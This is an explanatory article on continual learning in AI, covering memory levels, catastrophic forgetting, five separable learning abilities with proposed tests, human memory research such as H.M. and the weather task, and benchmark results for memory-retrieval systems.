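# Continual Learning in AI as Several Distinct Abilities

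## What are AI systems said to be unable to do after deployment?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep learning from new experience for as long as it is in use, much as a person picks up facts, skills and habits on the job. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since the late 1980s. It drew much wider attention in 2025, when several well-known figures in AI described the lack of continual learning as a main obstacle to building machines as generally capable as people. Others replied that current systems already learn after release, or soon would. The disagreement is partly about the technology and partly about what the term means.

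### From training to deployment

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

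*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, describes the life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops adjusting the weights and saves them. Testers examine the saved copy, and users then talk to that same copy for months. The post uses the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. While CodeBot is in service, its developer may collect feedback and use it to train a second version, but the version in service does not change. If CodeBot finished training in January, its weights contain nothing about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake that a user has corrected a hundred times.

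A model does adapt within a single conversation. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's messages, its own replies and any documents supplied by the user. If a user mentions in the first message that the company's financial year begins in April, the model can apply that in its tenth reply. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model's behaviour changes but its weights stay the same. In the simplest set-up, the next session starts from the same weights with an empty window. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen gives the example of someone who has written a paper with a model's help and must put that paper back into the window before starting on a follow-up.

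### Three places to keep what a system learns

Many products now reduce this loss by saving notes between sessions, so the claim that "models cannot learn after deployment" is too simple. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account, sorting systems by where they store what they learn.

In formal terms, a system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*) after turn *t* of session *s*. This state includes everything that experience might have changed, including earlier messages, saved notes and the weights. Given an input *x*, the system draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). In a fully frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, *z*(0,0), so the same question always produces the same distribution of answers, no matter who asks it or when. In a continual learner, the state changes,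 and the distribution can change with it.

At the first level, CL1, only the context window changes. Information builds up from turn to turn and disappears when the session ends. At the second level, CL2, the system can also write to an external store, such as a file or database, and read from it in later sessions. Chatbot memory features work this way. So do "skill files", which are written instructions that an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) can consult when a familiar job comes up. At the third level, CL3, experience during deployment changes the system's own parameters, usually its weights. A single product can combine all three levels. At CL2 and CL3, it can also keep what it learns from each user separate or pool it in one store or one set of weights.

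A note in external memory has no effect until the harness, the software around the model, finds it and copies it into the context window. The second level therefore depends on the first. The system must have written the note, must retrieve it at the right moment, and must have room for it in the context window. Changed weights need no retrieval because they take part in every answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two levels as already in wide use and the third, learning in the weights, as still being actively researched, so most deployed models lack the third.

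### Why developers freeze the weights

The classic reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Suppose a developer trains a network on contracts and afterwards only on medical notes. The second round adjusts the weights to reduce errors on medical notes, without measuring errors on contracts. Because the network uses the same weights for both, it may become much worse at contracts without any signal that this has happened. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990).

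The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to retrain the network on all the old and new data together. This protects the old abilities but takes a great deal of computation. *Continual Learning* (2023) put the training of recent large models at more than 10,000 GPU-days (a GPU is the kind of chip used for training) and called repeated retraining on that scale unsustainable. Engineers have methods that need less computation, such as mixing some old material in with the new, but none is dependable enough for a company to let it run unattended on whatever users type. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that one day's work yields very little useful training data, so trying to learn from it at runtime usually causes either forgetting or a change too small to matter.

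Sources disagree about how badly today's large models forget. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, presents forgetting as being as inevitable now as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Lampinen argues that larger networks interfere with themselves less, and that networks with broad earlier training forget less than networks trained from scratch. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the inner layers often still hold the relevant information, and retraining the output layers restores the performance. Lampinen also notes that companies train these models in several stages on very different kinds of data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

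That last argument is hard to answer within its scope, but engineers choose the data for those stages and test the result before anyone uses it. A model that learned from live conversations would have neither protection. Forgetting was the first reason to freeze a model's weights, but it is probably no longer the only reason to keep them frozen. Transformer notes that if users' reactions changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually wear away its original training. Oxford AIGI similarly points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and that the results of a safety test hold only while the model stays unchanged. Updating weights often, or differently for each user, is also expensive.

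### The saxophone lesson

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known version of this complaint in an essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025). He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show by tidying transcripts, picking out clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, but it bothered him more that they did not get better the way a new employee would.

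Patel's essay compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends a pupil away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker from them alone. When that pupil fails too, the teacher improves the notes and calls in a third. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Each pupil stands for a fresh session, and the notes stand for the prompt, the written instructions that a user can supply. Patel believed that prompts were the only means users had of teaching a model anything.

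The analogy is persuasive because playing an instrument is a skill that is hard to teach in words. Some of the essay's other examples don't involve such a skill. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarized long sessions to save room, and Patel found that it would then undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary. The tool had forgotten a fact, which one more sentence in the summary would have preserved.

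Co-writing failed differently. The model's suggestions were poor for several paragraphs, until Patel rewrote them and told it bluntly what was wrong. Its next suggestions were good, so it had absorbed the feedback and picked up some of his taste, but it lost both when the session closed. His human editors improved through practice. They noticed many small things and thought about what the audience responded to, and nobody had to build them a training exercise for each part of the job. Patel's broader complaint, that there is no way to give a model high-level feedback, is about a different ability, that of turning a remark such as "this drags" into better work on the next episode, with different material.

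Better notes might help a pupil avoid the first of these failures without bringing the pupil any closer to playing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that ordinary extra training of the weights would probably be enough for the podcasting jobs in question, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product. Greenblatt thinks people differ from models here only in degree, because they judge their own work better and learn more from each example. If that is right, at least part of Patel's difficulty came from a missing product feature rather than from something models are unable to do.

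Patel has kept to the main claim as the models have improved. The Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is subtitled "Labs are throwing away the most valuable data." In a November 2026 conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He also said that missing learning abilities limit what models can produce at work.

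### What counts as continual learning

Classical machine learning has the narrowest test of continual learning. A researcher trains a network on task A, then B, then C, and checks whether it can do C without having become worse at A and B. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who builds tests of learning ability, describes this tradition in a talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), and asks for learning that also happens as the data arrive, needs few examples and stays stable over long periods.

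Lampinen defines continual learning most broadly, as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Avoiding damage is only part of this ability. He emphasizes how earlier learning makes later learning easier, as when a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster.

A third definition comes from *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, which calls an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". In the clearest case, a persistent update is a change that arises in use and still affects behaviour after the session ends, though the series also counts learning within a very long context as a weaker form. Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no question, but how effectively it learns is a matter of degree. That depends on whether the updates are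 constant, whether they efficiently add useful knowledge and abilities, and whether the agent keeps its existing abilities.

For example, a user might tell an assistant with frozen weights and a small database that her favourite colour is green, and the harness saves the fact. A week later she asks for a birthday card and gets a green one. Under the LessWrong definition, the assistant is a continual learner, but a weak one, because it has gained only one fact and has kept its older abilities only because its weights haven't changed. For Pacchiardi and colleagues, it clearly belongs to the second level.

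In the Oxford AIGI post, Fazl Barez argues that looking up a user's name or a document is not continual learning, because the weights do not change. Barez also co-wrote the Pacchiardi paper, which does count such storage. The texts' different purposes can explain the disagreement. The post is about changes that are hard to undo, and anyone can delete a database entry, whereas no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The paper is about testing, and a tester has to worry about anything that makes a system behave differently later.

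Under Lampinen's definition, the answer depends on whether storing one fact counts as improvement, since the assistant is no better at designing cards than before. The classical test has nothing to measure here, because no training took place. A network that learned five image-sorting tasks in a row in a laboratory, lost none of them, and never changed again after release would get a perfect score on the classical test but would not qualify under the LessWrong definition.

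*Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey of AI safety researchers who had read a draft of the LessWrong series. They disagreed about its one-sentence definition of continual learning, though everyone who scored it gave it at least five out of ten. According to two comments, the definition requires changes to the model's weights. That reading would exclude a model that writes skill files for itself, but the series counts such files as an early form of continual learning. Another respondent found the definition too loose to support a forecast.

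The forecasts collected in the same post also predict different things. In February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected skills and context to solve most of the problem, and this to be clear within the year. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. An AI working as a video editor, for example, would after six months understand the channel and its audience as well as a human colleague would.

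## Which separate abilities does continual learning combine?

Someone who becomes good at a job over six months has learned several kinds of things, and a machine could learn some of them without the others. Suppose a company puts an AI assistant on its accounts team. In the first week, a client sends a new address. Over the following months, the assistant matches thousands of invoices to payments and handles several dozen billing disputes. Then an auditor reports that money from the spring went into the wrong year's accounts. Meanwhile, the manager, who used to like long reports, starts to prefer short ones. A good human colleague would learn something from each of these events.

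### Five abilities and a test for each

Factual memory is the ability to take in, keep, revise and recall specific facts. An assistant that is told a client's new address shows this ability if it sends the next letter there. To test it, an examiner gives the assistant the address once, closes the session and asks for the address some weeks later. The examiner then gives a newer address and checks that the assistant stops using the old one. A searchable database could pass this test without getting any faster at tasks such as reconciling invoices.

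Skill acquisition means learning through practice to carry out a procedure faster, more reliably or with less computation. To test this, the examiner compares the assistant's work on the first and hundredth batches of invoices, measuring the minutes taken, computation used and mistakes made. The batches have to be equally hard, and the invoices have to be new, or the assistant could do well by remembering old answers. A program that improves its own matching script after each batch could pass even if it couldn't name any of the clients.

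Consolidation turns many particular experiences into durable general knowledge. For example, after sixty disputes, an attentive clerk might notice that most of them began when a client changed an order after work had started. A fair test of this ability removes the records of the sixty disputes, keeps whatever the assistant has learned from them, and presents a new dispute with an unfamiliar client. If the records stayed, the assistant could look up the most similar case and copy the answer, which takes only factual memory. A statistical model fitted to the disputes might pass this test without being able to describe any one of them.

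Responding to the auditor's report takes a different ability, credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. The report shows which total is wrong but not which decision caused the error, and the assistant has made thousands of entries since. An examiner could test this ability by planting one faulty practice among many sound ones, reporting the resulting error months later, and checking whether the assistant identifies that practice and leaves the rest alone. The examiner should also provide a complete log, so that poor memory does not affect the result. A program that analyses logs and keeps nothing afterwards could do well on this test.

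Preference updating is changing behaviour to match what a person or organisation now wants. The long reports contained no mistakes, but the manager now wants shorter ones. In the test, the manager starts cutting paragraphs without saying why. The assistant should then shorten the manager's reports, leave other readers' reports as they were, and return to longer ones if the manager wants them again. A program that tracks how much each reader cuts could do this without any knowledge of accounts.

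Ordinary work requires several of these abilities at once. The assistant cannot trace an error through months of entries it did not keep, and it cannot draw a rule from disputes it has forgotten. The tests isolate each ability by supplying what the others would normally provide. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a similar list, in which a system in a changing world needs to update its knowledge, build up skills, adjust to feedback and consolidate long-term memory. The survey mentions shifting user requirements separately, as something that models face in use.

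Showing that any real learner has one of these abilities without another is harder than writing five tests for them. The best evidence comes from patients who lost one kind of learning but kept others, whom researchers have studied since the 1950s.

### Facts, events and skills in human memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which holds events tied to a time and place, from semantic memory, which holds general facts and the meanings of words. A clerk can know an address from semantic memory without having an episodic memory of the phone call about it.

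Episodic memory, which is memory for events, can be impaired while semantic memory, which is general knowledge, stays intact. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* describes H.C., a 22-year-old woman whose hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, was about 30 percent smaller than normal. She did badly on tests of memory for personal and public events, but her general knowledge was intact. However, according to *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*, semantic memories often grow out of episodic ones as the time and place fade, and later researchers have come to see the two as interdependent. For the accounts assistant, both count as factual memory, though the audit depends more on a record of events and the letter only on the current address.

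The neuroscientist Larry Squire drew a broader distinction, between declarative and non-declarative memory. Declarative memory is everything a person can consciously recall, which covers both of Tulving's kinds. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, explain that a declarative memory represents the world and can therefore be true or false. Non-declarative memory is neither true nor false, and it appears only in what a person does. It includes skills, habits, simple conditioning and priming, which is a quicker response to something encountered before.

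Much of this division goes back to one patient, H.M. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including about half of the hippocampus, to relieve his epilepsy. H.M. kept his intelligence but could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner began testing him in 1955. In one task, mirror drawing, he traced a figure while seeing it only in a mirror, which made familiar hand movements go wrong. *The Nature of Amnesia*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that his errors fell over three days. In a 2013 AAAS conference abstract, Milner recalled that he learned at a normal rate but did not know, on the last trial, that he had done the task before.

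For some time researchers treated movement skills as a special case. Then, in 1980, Neal Cohen and Squire found that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, although they remembered the words and the task poorly. Reading is more like reconciling invoices than tracing a figure is, so this result is stronger evidence for a general split between facts and skills.

In another experiment that Squire and Wixted describe, participants saw eight pairs of objects and had to learn which object in each pair was correct. Healthy volunteers memorized the answers in fewer than 80 trials. Profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000, but eventually got over 90 percent right. When the researchers changed the format of the task, the patients' performance collapsed. What they had learned worked only in the setting where they had learned it. A high score on familiar questions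 can therefore come from two different kinds of learning, and test designers have to change the questions to find out which.

### The weather experiment and its critics

A single kind of memory could explain H.M.'s case more simply, if remembering a conversation demands more of it than mirror drawing does. Damage would then destroy the harder ability first. To rule this out, researchers needed patients with the opposite pattern, who could remember the practice session but could not learn the task.

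Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, compared amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease but no dementia. Parkinson's disease damages the neostriatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in movement and habits. Both groups had to learn to predict which of two outcomes would follow from combinations of cues.

*What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual form of this task. A participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, in 14 possible combinations, guesses whether an imaginary city will have rain or sunshine, and gets feedback after each guess. One card goes with rain 75 percent of the time and another goes with sunshine 75 percent of the time. The other two are weak clues, each favouring one outcome 57 percent of the time. Remembering a particular trial helps little because the same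 cards can precede rain on one trial and sunshine on the next, so the participant has to learn the odds gradually.

The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little of the training session, while the patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to learn the task. Because each group succeeded where the other failed (a double dissociation), the results are hard to explain by one test being harder than the other. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the two damaged regions support separate learning systems that work in parallel.

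The learning was modest. In an earlier study, *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that amnesic patients improved from 50 percent correct, which is chance, to about 65 percent, at the same rate as healthy people. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* claims normal performance for at least the first 50 trials, so conscious memory may still help later in training.

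Critics have questioned whether people learn the cards unconsciously. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* reviews studies in which participants learned the strong cards first and also rated them as more important, which suggests that they knew what they had learned. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found that healthy older adults and patients with Parkinson's disease both did badly on the weather task, but only the patients did badly on a second category-learning task. Price concluded that the weather task depends on explicit reasoning.

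Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, defended the older view. They compared the usual version of the task, in which participants guess the weather, with one in which they study cards and weather together. Cutting the training time from seven seconds to three lowered accuracy in the study version but not in the guessing version, even though people in both versions gained less explicit knowledge. If accuracy depended only on explicit knowledge, it should have fallen in both.

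A more radical objection is that there are no separate systems. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* discusses simulations by David Shanks and colleagues, who treated amnesia as a slower learning rate in a single system. A slow learner cannot store an event that happens once, but can still refine a skill over hundreds of attempts. The paper calls this evidence suggestive but weak, because a learning rate that is too high can also harm performance on complex tasks. It reports that amnesic people learned quickly on its own test. A slower rate also doesn't explain why the Parkinson's patients remembered the session but could not learn the cards.

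The case against treating "non-declarative" memory as one thing is stronger. Reber (2013) points out that researchers define it by an absence, as memory that operates without awareness or without the medial temporal lobe, a definition that does not explain how it works. The category also splits further. Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996), in *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, found that the disease affected performance differently on two tasks that amnesic people perform normally. In mice, according to Neuroscience News' *Two Learning Systems in the Brain Reveal How Habits Are Formed*, early learning depends on how rewarding an action turns out to be, and a separate signal based on repetition takes over once the habit has formed.

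So there is good human evidence for separating facts from skills, however many systems there turn out to be, but it does not isolate skill from feedback. Shohamy (2004) links the learning impairments in Parkinson's disease to the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in processing feedback. The weather task gives feedback immediately after each guess. None of these experiments measured how people handle feedback like an audit, which arrives months later and covers thousands of entries.

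### A fast store and a slow one

The split between facts and skills leaves out consolidation. The best-known account of consolidation in the brain is complementary learning systems theory. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed it in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), based partly on experiments with artificial neural networks.

An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern and changes its own connections enough that a fragment can later bring back the whole. Hearing the client's name can then bring back the new address after only one or a few exposures. The experience changes connections in the neocortex only slightly. During sleep, rest or deliberate recall, the hippocampus replays the pattern to the neocortex, and each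 replay adds another small change there. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The slowness has a purpose. In the networks that McClelland and colleagues studied, each training step changes a weight *w* by

Δ*w* = −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *E* is the error on the current example and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If ε is small and different examples alternate, changes that suit only one example tend to cancel out, and changes that suit many examples add up. The researchers trained a network in this way on simple statements about living things, such as that a robin can fly, going through the whole set 500 times. It came to represent similar things by similar internal patterns, although nobody had specified what those patterns should be. A network that took in each new item in one large step would risk losing this structure to catastrophic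 forgetting. Replay lets the brain keep a new item at once and mix it gradually with older ones.

The strongest evidence comes from animals. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Fading alone would have made older memories worse, so the result suggests that the memories had changed their form or location over time. In recordings from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells in rats, patterns of joint firing during exploration also reappeared when the animals later rested or slept. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was then little direct evidence of the hippocampus reinstating patterns in the neocortex.

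In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland extended the theory to intelligent agents in general, arguing that all such agents need both a fast system and a slow one. They added that replay can give more weight to experiences that matter for a goal. For example, an accounts clerk might mentally replay one expensive dispute many times and not replay fifty routine ones at all.

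The theory supports separating the quick storage of a fact from the slow discovery of what many cases have in common. It gives less support to Tulving's distinction, because McClelland and colleagues see "no special distinction" between tasks that draw on events, facts and concepts. All three kinds of memory start in the hippocampus and can end up in the neocortex. Neuroscientists also use "consolidation" more broadly than it is defined above. For them, an address that a clerk has recalled a hundred times has been consolidated, even though the clerk has drawn no general lesson from it.

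### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers often borrow these ideas. For example, in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give a robot a log of events and a separate table of facts computed from it, and trace the design back to Tulving, Squire and the two-store theory. One could also compare the context window to working memory, saved notes to the hippocampus, the weights to the neocortex and skill files to the memory for skills. This comparison partly fits, because the harness can save a note after a single event and training changes weights in small steps. But most deployed products have no equivalent of replay, since their notes never alter the weights.

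A language model's weights also hold facts and skills together, such as the capital of France and the ability to translate French. McClelland and colleagues describe the neocortex similarly. Repeating one association, such as a word and its meaning, leaves a fact in the connections, while meeting many examples of one relation, such as that between spelling and sound, leaves a skill. A skill file is a written description, and by Squire's definition it looks declarative because its instructions can be true or false. An assistant with a skill file can recite the steps for reconciling invoices but may still carry them out slowly and badly. H.M., by contrast, could do the mirror drawing but could not recall having learned it.

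The context window is much larger than human working memory. People can typically hold three or four simple visual objects in mind, according to Squire and Wixted, and H.M. could repeat six digits but never seven, even after 25 attempts at the same string. Hou and colleagues mention windows of a million tokens (short pieces of text) or more. Text also stays in the window until the harness removes it, whereas H.M. lost a number as soon as something distracted him. However, a model may use some parts of the text in its window poorly.

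A more important difference is how the parts depend on one another. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes patients with the reverse of H.M.'s problem, who could repeat only about two digits but could still move new information into long-term memory. An assistant that relies on notes has no such second route, because it can use its notes only through the context window. The human systems also overlap in time. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that episodic memory can operate within a minute, and that changes in the connections between brain cells can last from milliseconds to a lifetime. Language models have a sharp line between the current conversation and everything before it because of how engineers build them.

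Credit assignment and preference updating are not on this map because neither is a memory store. Finding the cause of the audit error means reasoning about a record, wherever it is kept, and this is hard because of the delay and the number of possible causes. Squire and Wixted do count preferences among the dispositions that non-declarative memory creates, but they mean a person's own preferences, which past events have shaped outside awareness. The assistant has to follow someone else's preferences. It could save "keep reports under two pages" as an ordinary fact and still fail by missing the signs that the manager had changed their mind.

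Memory research therefore supports the first three abilities to different degrees but provides little evidence about the last two. The case for listing those two separately is practical, since they have different tests and an assistant with perfect recall could fail both.

### Dividing by when, where and how

Hou and colleagues divide the subject another way, by when learning happens, where its results are stored, and how it works. They argue that classical research assumed learning happened in a training stage before release, was stored in the weights, and worked by gradient updates, the small error-reducing steps described above, on data that someone had already collected. Current systems depart from each of these assumptions.

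"When" can now mean the original training, later rounds of training, or use after release. "Where" can mean the weights or the harness. Hou and colleagues divide the harness into memory, skills and protocols (rules such as system prompts and instruction files). "How" covers gradient updates on existing data, gradient updates on the model's own new attempts, and methods that compute no gradient, such as writing a note or merging the weights of two models. A method is classified by its answers to all three questions. It can have more than one answer to a question, and its answers can change over time.

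If the assistant saves the new address in a file, it learns during use, in the memory part of the harness, without gradient updates. If the developer later trains the model on the company's correspondence, the same address may enter the weights through gradient updates. The profile has changed in timing, location and method, but the ability is still factual memory. One file could also hold the address, a procedure for invoices, a rule about disputes and the manager's taste in reports, so a single profile can serve four abilities with very different success.

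The two divisions serve different purposes. An engineer choosing a method, or a safety tester checking what might change after release, needs to know when, where and how the system learns. Someone deciding whether the assistant can do the job needs the five tests. "Memory files solve continual learning" is a claim about where the system learns, and it could be true for addresses but not for audits.

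For all five tests, Hou and colleagues also require the system to learn through its own experience. They don't count a harness that people keep improving by hand as continual learning, although it performs some of the same functions. If the accounts manager reads the sixty disputes and writes the rule into the assistant's instructions, the assistant will handle the next dispute better, but only because the manager did the consolidation.

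## Can deployed systems learn new facts and discard old ones?

Current products handle factual memory better than any other part of continual learning, though they are much better at some parts of it than at others. Suppose Corvane, a client of the accounts team, emails the assistant to say that Omar Brandt has replaced Ines Falk as its chief executive. The assistant has to store this fact and find it again when a question calls for it. It also has to combine the fact with what it already knows. An older note says that Corvane's chief executive signs every order above £50,000, so the assistant has to infer that Brandt now signs those orders. Finally, it has to replace the old fact, so that letters stop going to Falk.

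Some answers should stay the same. If someone asks who signed last year's contract, the answer is still Falk. Other answers become uncertain. According to a note, the chief executive's secretary, Petra Holm, arranges meetings, but the email contains nothing about whether she is staying. If someone asks who arranges meetings now, the assistant should reply that it doesn't know.

### From a stored note to an answer

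Retrieval is the search that brings stored text back into the context window. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a deliberately plain version. Their program cuts past conversations into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the program compares *q* with the vector *d* of every stored passage:

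similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is highest when they point the same way. The program takes the 128 closest passages. A slower model then reads each one together with the question and picks the best 15. The harness pastes these into the context window, and the language model then answers.

A system can also skip the search and paste in as much of the history as fits. This avoids the risk of searching for the wrong thing, but the model must reread it all for each question. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on LongMemEval, a widely used set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The system that pasted in the history read about 127,000 tokens per question and got 51 percent right. Three search-based systems read between 1,800 and 6,500 tokens per question and got 71 to 73 percent right.

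Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now carry preferences and past conversations from one session to the next. Memory systems often process a conversation before saving it. Mem0, for example, uses a language model to extract short facts and decide whether to add, update or remove an entry. Letta keeps a small block of notes in every prompt and maintains a larger, searchable archive. The surrounding software can search saved notes automatically before each reply, or the model can start a search itself, which requires some cue that a relevant note may exist.

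### Results by operation

*LongMemEval* (2024) sorts its questions into types that roughly match the four operations. Questions about something the user said in a single session test storing and finding. Questions that draw on several sessions or depend on dates also require reasoning. Knowledge-update questions are about a fact that has changed.

The table below gives four results from late 2026. The first is Bao and colleagues' result for plain retrieval. The results for HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem come from the HEAMS comparison. HippoRAG 2 links stored passages through a graph of people and things, while MilaMem keeps each message as written and marks outdated ones. The highest score comes from *MemStrata* (2026), which describes a memory system paired with a fairly small model that runs locally.

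| Percent correct on LongMemEval | Plain retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | MilaMem | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Bao and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | *MemStrata* |
| One fact the user stated | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| Several sessions combined | 77.7 | 65.4 | 60.9 | 88.0 |
| Dates and order of events | 81.5 | 51.9 | 60.9 | 93.2 |
| Updated facts | 91.0 | 74.4 | 82.1 | 94.9 |
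| All questions | 87.5 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 92.6 |

The memory systems were tested with different answering models, so the columns can't be used to rank them. The differences within each column are more informative. Every system found a single stated fact at least 94 percent of the time, and most of the losses came from questions that needed several facts at once.

Systems have more room to improve on harder tests such as *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tests what an agent has learned about particular websites from up to 500 recordings of earlier work, about 115 million tokens in all. The paper's best system, a coding agent that searches the recordings as files, averaged 72.5 percent, while the strongest standard retrieval system averaged 48.5 percent. On the smaller of two collections, the coding agent scored 82 percent on questions about a site's fixed features and 48 percent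 on questions about its recurring pitfalls.

### The case that storage is solved

*Continual learning's open problem is behaviour, not knowledge*, a short online note, argues that ordinary data engineering has already solved the knowledge half of continual learning. Databases, file systems and search indexes can hold far more than a model's weights can, and adding an entry does not disturb the rest of the system. On this view, recording that a company has a new chief executive is a routine database update.

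Bao and colleagues provide good evidence for a version of this claim. Their plain search beat every specialized memory system in six of seven comparisons. They also found that updates and deletions that changed Mem0's stored facts made up less than 2 percent of its decisions on two tests. When they switched these operations off, so that Mem0 could only add entries, its accuracy on one of the tests rose from 67.4 to 69.4 percent. *Reglos* (2026), which presents a more elaborate memory system, reports that plain retrieval did slightly better than its own system on LongMemEval's updated facts, by 88.5 percent to 85.9. When the answering model is given both the old and the new statement, it can often identify the current one.

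This evidence mostly concerns questions whose wording points to the answer. *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes that every answer in LongMemEval is stated outright in the conversation. That would be true of "Who is Corvane's chief executive?" but not of "Who has to sign this £80,000 order?", because no message says that Brandt signs large orders.

### When the question does not point to the fact

A search for who signs the order will probably find the note about signatures because its wording is similar. It may well miss the email about Brandt, especially if the email says only that Omar takes over from Ines on Monday. The assistant then combines an accurate rule with an old message naming Falk and gives the wrong name.

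*MEME* (2026) tests such changes in 100 invented histories. In some questions, a stated rule determines a new answer, as with the signature. In others, the old answer has become uncertain, as with Petra Holm. Six memory systems averaged 3 percent on the first type and 2 percent on the second, although most had stored both the rule and the change.

On the same test, Bao and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly the relevant evidence in order, and it got 82 percent of the rule-based questions right. It got 48 percent with the whole history in its window and less than 4 percent with the passages that plain retrieval found. The model could usually make the inference, so most of the loss came from evidence that never reached it. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, got under 2 percent even with perfect evidence, so retrieval is not the only obstacle.

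One set-up in *MEME* did considerably better. It used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to maintain a file of notes. When a change arrived, the model inferred some of its consequences and immediately added them to the file. In the Corvane case, it would add that Brandt now signs large orders, so a later search for signatures would find that line directly. This approach cost about 23 times as much as the baseline, and it depends on the model inferring the right consequences before anyone asks about them.

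### Old facts beside new ones

A similarity search can return the wrong chief executive even when the question is direct, because "Falk runs Corvane" and "Brandt runs Corvane" match "Who runs Corvane now?" about equally well. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. Simple similarity search put an outdated value first 53 percent of the time.

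Sorting the top results by date put the current value first for 92.5 percent of questions, but it left the outdated statement just below it in the context window. Accuracy fell from 56 to 33 percent for one of the two models that answered the questions.

To isolate the cause, Murshed compared two set-ups that returned the same top statement for all 468 test questions. One kept older versions of the fact, which filled some of the next four places in the results, and the other had overwritten them. The same answering model got 33 percent right with the older versions present and 98 percent without them. Showing the year of each statement in the prompt raised the score with older versions to 98 percent. Neither answering model was among the strongest of late 2026, and better ones may need less help. Still, dates appear to fix much of this problem, as long as they are correct and the system passes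 them to the model.

Graphiti, for example, which stores facts as a graph, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use these marks, the accuracy of the final answers rose from 59 to 89 percent.

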